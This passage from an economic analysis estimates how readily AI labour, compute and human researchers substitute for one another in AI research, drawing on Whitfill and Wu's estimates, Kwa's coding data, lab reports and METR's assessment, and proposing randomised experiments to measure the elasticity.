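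The near-frontier estimate is less precise than the standard errors in the table suggest. They allow for correlation within each company, but that method is unreliable with only four companies. When Whitfill and Wu simulated errors in their data, the standard error of the main near-frontier estimate rose to 0.42, which extends the 95 per cent range up to a sigma of about 0.72. So even if this version is correct, the data are consistent with both fixed proportions and the rho of -0.4 that Davidson attributes to Epoch AI's argument about compute bottlenecks.

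### Objections and replies

In the online version, Whitfill and Wu leaned towards the near-frontier model. They reasoned that if the compute version were correct, adding training compute to the equation should not have changed the slope. They conceded that this argument is far from conclusive. It is weaker still because they calculate E from T. Any error in T therefore also enters the equation's dependent variable, so adding T could change the slope even if the compute version were correct.

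One commenter pointed out that the data greatly understate how much compute OpenAI used. The paper's method values OpenAI's research compute at about $30 million, but OpenAI spent at least $1 billion on it in 2024. Whitfill and Wu replied that the error doesn't change the estimate of sigma if it is a constant factor, or if it varies in a way unrelated to prices. They agreed that the discrepancy should make people more uncertain about the estimates.

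A more basic objection is that AI companies may not minimise costs in the way the method requires. A cost-minimising company would divide its spending between researchers and chips in proportion to how much 1 per cent more of each would raise its output. A commenter guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would raise its output 1.5-fold and doubling its chips only 1.18-fold. If so, minimising costs would mean spending about 2.5 times as much on researchers as on chips. The commenter put the actual ratio at 0.28, about a ninth of that.

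Whitfill and Wu answered with figures for OpenAI, which spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. If the commenter's guesses are right, that ratio of 0.7 still leaves a gap of about 3.5-fold. They accepted that fast hiring has its own costs and that large chip buyers may get discounts, either of which could bias the estimate of sigma. They also agreed that sigma may have changed over the decade. If it is falling, an intelligence explosion could start and then die out once sigma drops below 1.

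Another objection was that better algorithms let the same chips run more experiments. Whitfill and Wu accepted that their compute version would then be wrong, because it understates how quickly compute became cheaper. Correcting this adds the same amount to the growth of compute per employee and the growth of w/r, the wage relative to the price of compute, which pulls sigma towards 1. For example, if w/r rose by 0.3 a year in logarithms and algorithmic efficiency doubled every eight months, a sigma of 2.58 would become about 1.35, and rho would fall from 0.61 to 0.26.

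### Values borrowed from capital and labour

Most forecasting models take their elasticity from the wider economy. Tadepalli reports a range of 0.5 to 0.67 from three of them: Davidson's 2023 model of AI takeoff, a model by Korinek and Suh, and GATE, Epoch AI's model of how AI automation affects the economy. Tadepalli's own central value of 0.61 and upper limit of 0.83 come from GATE.

Borrowing estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour makes some sense, because that elasticity equals the elasticity between tasks as long as no task moves between labour and capital. However, these estimates cover tasks across the whole economy rather than those in AI research.

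According to Kwa, the AI Futures Project's model instead assumes something similar to Cobb-Douglas for labour and compute. Forecasters who worry about the same bottleneck can therefore start from a rho of about 0 or about -0.6, and no measurement of AI research shows which is more accurate.

Economists disagree about sigma even for capital and labour. Oberfield and Raval built their estimate of 0.7 from data on individual American factories. It includes both substitution within each factory and the shift of production towards factories that use more of the cheaper input. A meta-analysis by Gechert and co-authors collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies, with a mean of 0.9. After correcting for publication bias and weaknesses in method, they put sigma at 0.3.

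These differences greatly change the ceiling on research effort in the task-based model. If AI can perform 90 per cent of research tasks, the ceiling is 27 times the human-only level at a sigma of 0.3, about 370 times at GATE's 0.61, and ten billion times at 0.9. Nobody could supply enough AI labour to approach the last figure, but a ceiling of 27 would soon limit research effort.

### Stretching the estimates

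Economists estimate the elasticity between capital and labour from modest changes, such as the roughly 1.5-fold rise in American capital relative to labour between 1947 and 1960. Forecasts of AI research apply these estimates to increases of a thousandfold or more. At a thousandfold increase, a function with a sigma of 0.7 and equal weights gives a seventh of the Cobb-Douglas output. Price data can distinguish the two functions better than output data can, but only over the range that the data cover, so it is an assumption that sigma stays constant beyond that range.

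Charles Jones's hypothesis that firms adapt their methods over time gives a reason to expect a higher sigma in the long run. Suppose a laboratory can choose among many research methods, each using AI and people in fixed proportions:

R = min(uN, vH)

Sigma is zero within any one method. Suppose also that the available methods all have u × v = 1, so a method that gets ten times as much from each person gets a tenth as much from each unit of AI labour.

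With N = H = 1, the best method has u = v = 1, and research effort is 1. If AI labour rises to 100 and the laboratory keeps its old method, research effort stays at 1. If it switches to the method with u = 0.1 and v = 10, research effort rises to 10, which is the Cobb-Douglas value. Switching to the best method gives the Cobb-Douglas value at any other ratio too, so sigma is 1 in the long run even though no single method allows any substitution.

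The main question is whether such methods exist. At a thousand units of AI labour per person, the laboratory would need a way to get the same research result with about a thirtieth of the human time. Firms have had generations to find ways of using more machines per worker, but research with abundant AI labour has barely begun.

Using a long-run sigma in the task-based model can also count the same adaptation twice. Economies adapt partly by giving machines tasks that people used to do, which in that model is a rise in m, the share of tasks AI can perform. Long-run estimates of sigma from economic history already include some of this shift. Tadepalli's model lets m rise separately, so it needs the lower, short-run sigma. A two-input model with fixed weights can capture the adaptation only through sigma, so a higher value makes more sense there.

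Today's estimates of rho could also be too high because AI labour is still scarce. In the task-based model, AI and people are perfect substitutes at this stage, so an economist studying a laboratory would find a rho near 1 even if the tasks were strong complements.

Finally, all these estimates measure labour by the number of workers. A commenter on Whitfill and Wu's paper suggested that faster or more capable researchers might make up for missing compute even if more researchers could not. Whitfill and Wu agreed that they had treated all labour as the same. Their data cannot test the suggestion, because no company could hire people who think ten times faster than other people. If better AI models improve the choice of experiments, an estimate based on headcounts could understate how well AI can make up for missing compute, even if it is accurate for human researchers.

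### What researchers' time reveals

The closest thing to a direct estimate comes from how AI has changed researchers' working days. Kwa's analysis of Anthropic's code concerns substitution between coding and other research work. In the task-based model, this kind of elasticity also determines how easily AI can replace people once AI labour is abundant.

Kwa starts from the eightfold rise in code merged per person and assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI. For each sigma, the model gives the coding speed-up that would produce this rise and the share of their time researchers would now spend coding.

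| rho | sigma | Speed-up in coding | Share of time now spent on coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| -2.3 | 0.3 | 114 | 3.5 per cent |
| -1 | 0.5 | 23 | 17 per cent |
| -0.43 | 0.7 | 12.5 | 32 per cent |
| 0 | 1 | 8 | 50 per cent |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.8 | 83 per cent |

Fixed proportions are impossible here. If other work could not be replaced at all, even infinitely fast coding would only double the amount of code, because researchers could at most double their time on everything else. Kwa thinks that coding is less than 23 times as fast as before and that Anthropic's staff still spend more than 17 per cent of their time on it. If so, sigma is at least 0.5 and rho is at least -1.

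This is useful evidence against the strongest bottlenecks, but it doesn't rule out any of the borrowed values. It also depends on the quality of the code. Kwa's rough central estimate is that people using AI write 1.83 times as much code for the same job. Adjusted for that, the true increase would be about 4.4-fold, and the same reasoning would allow a sigma as low as 0.38, or a rho of -1.6.

A company could replace Kwa's guess about time with a measurement. Let t be the share of time that researchers now spend on coding and k the speed-up in coding. If they started at half and divide their time efficiently, then

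sigma = 1 + ln[t/(1 - t)]/ln k

If the amount of code rises eightfold, k is 4/t, where t is the share of their time that researchers now spend on coding. Sigma is then 0.67 if t is 30 per cent and 1.49 if it is 70 per cent. We could therefore use ordinary records of working time to tell whether coding and other research work are complements or substitutes.

The formula can mislead if researchers do not divide their time efficiently. Kwa notes that coding may simply be more fun with AI, which would make sigma look too high. AI may also help with work other than coding. In a survey of 130 people described in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, staff reported a fourfold gain, though Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. Under Cobb-Douglas, the rise in code explains only a factor of 2.83, so AI would also have to double productivity in everything else to reach four.

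In an earlier Anthropic survey, staff reported spending slightly less time on each category of task and producing considerably more. The drop in time suggests mild complementarity, but the reported productivity gain was only 50 per cent. If coding had become 1.5 times as fast, its share of time would have fallen from 50 per cent to 45 per cent at a sigma of 0.5, or risen to 60 per cent at a sigma of 2. A survey based on memory could easily miss the fall to 45 per cent.

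### What companies have published

Most of the published data measure how much work AI does, so they are better evidence about m and N than about rho. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that Claude, its AI model, wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged in May 2026. AI would write that much of the code at any rho if it became good enough at coding.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research AI performs and how the company allocates its compute. According to Tadepalli, it divides the company's research and development into 378 task categories, weights each by staff time and rates how far AI has automated it. Overall, Claude leads about a quarter of the work, as Campbell reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026).

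If we treat this as a rough value of m, the task-based ceiling on research effort is 1.8 times the human-only level at rho = -1, 2.5 times at -0.5 and 6 times at -0.2. AI can presumably perform more tasks than it leads, so the true ceilings are probably higher. We can't use the figure for m to tell which value of rho is right.

Ratings for each task, along with staff time at two dates, would be more useful than the total, because an economist could check whether people moved out of automated work and how quickly. But Tadepalli notes that Anthropic published only aggregate shares, without the list of tasks or the individual ratings. Epoch AI has published a list of more than sixty AI research tasks, each scored from 0 to 5 for automation. The scores are Epoch AI's own judgments, and they too measure what AI can do rather than how tasks combine.

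Kahn reported in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) that OpenAI says its agents do three days of work for every day its human researchers do. Taken literally, this means N is about three times H, which is too close to the baseline of N = H to reveal much about rho. With equal weights, going from N = H to N = 3H raises research effort 1.5-fold at rho = -1, 1.7-fold at rho = 0 and twofold at rho = 1. If AI can perform more than 75 per cent of the tasks, the task-based model still treats AI and people as perfect substitutes at this ratio.

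OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that researchers are writing code faster and running more experiments. It also warns that overall progress probably won't keep pace with these measures, because research has many potential bottlenecks. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026) covers two quantities that bear directly on rho: the use of agents relative to the cost of human labour, and how researchers divide their time.

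Spending data could in principle be used to estimate rho between AI and human labour. In the CES function, the ratio of spending on AI to spending on people is proportional to (N/H)^rho. If N/H rises tenfold and the spending ratio doubles, rho is about 0.3. If the spending ratio stays the same, rho is 0, and if it halves, rho is about -0.3.

Rho is hard to estimate from spending because companies also spend more on AI when it learns to do new tasks. The share of OpenAI's research compute that runs models for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months. If AI labour grew by about as much, the formula would give a rho close to 1, but it is more likely that the share grew because the agents became good enough to use. To separate the effect of price from that of ability, a company would have to compare periods in which the price of AI labour changed but its abilities did not.

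Outside evaluators have had similar trouble getting the data they need. METR spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's findings that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI accounts for roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration. The speed-up ranges from a factor of 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks.

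At a lambda of 0.7, doubling the pace of progress takes 2.7 times the research effort. An observed doubling would therefore rule out the two-input function with rho = -1 and a = 0.5, which caps research effort at 2 times its starting level. But raising the weight a to 0.7 lifts that cap to 3.3 times. A speed-up of 1.1 is consistent with any rho.

METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which is mild evidence against a very low ceiling. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this.

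### Experiments that would measure rho

Whitfill has since argued, with Anson Ho of Epoch AI, that we would now learn more from experiments than from further analysis of existing data. They propose, for example, giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how budget size affects the software improvements they find. Random assignment removes the main weakness of the company data, where budgets, wages and model size all grew together.

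They also suggest testing how well algorithms developed in small training runs work in large ones. This would help decide between Whitfill and Wu's two versions. But a test at the scale of the largest models would need the compute for a frontier training run, which few organisations have.

The same approach could measure rho for AI and human labour if a company varied both. It could give similar projects to four groups of teams: a standard group, one with ten times the AI labour, one with ten times the people, and one with ten times both. It would then divide the gain from increasing both inputs by the product of the gains from increasing each one alone. The table gives this ratio for research effort, with a = 0.5 and N = H in the standard group, for a tenfold increase and for a doubling.

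| rho | Inputs doubled | Inputs raised tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| -1 | 1.13 | 3.0 |
| -0.4 | 1.05 | 1.7 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.53 |

A ratio above 1 means the inputs are gross complements, and a ratio below 1 means they are gross substitutes. If the company measures progress instead of effort, it gets the same ratio raised to the power lambda. This changes the size of the ratio but not whether it is above or below 1, so the company could learn the sign of rho without knowing lambda. It could also learn lambda by raising both inputs tenfold, which would multiply progress by 10^lambda.

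Doubling the inputs would be too small a change, because output varies between research projects by far more than the 5 per cent that separates a rho of -0.4 from Cobb-Douglas. A tenfold increase would be expensive but much more informative. The teams would also need enough AI labour to saturate the tasks it can perform. Otherwise, they would measure only the early stage in which AI and people are interchangeable.

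Recruiting participants may be the hardest step. Kwa reports that METR could not run a randomised trial of AI's effect on productivity because developers were too keen to keep using AI. An experiment that gives some teams more AI without taking it away from anyone might avoid that problem.
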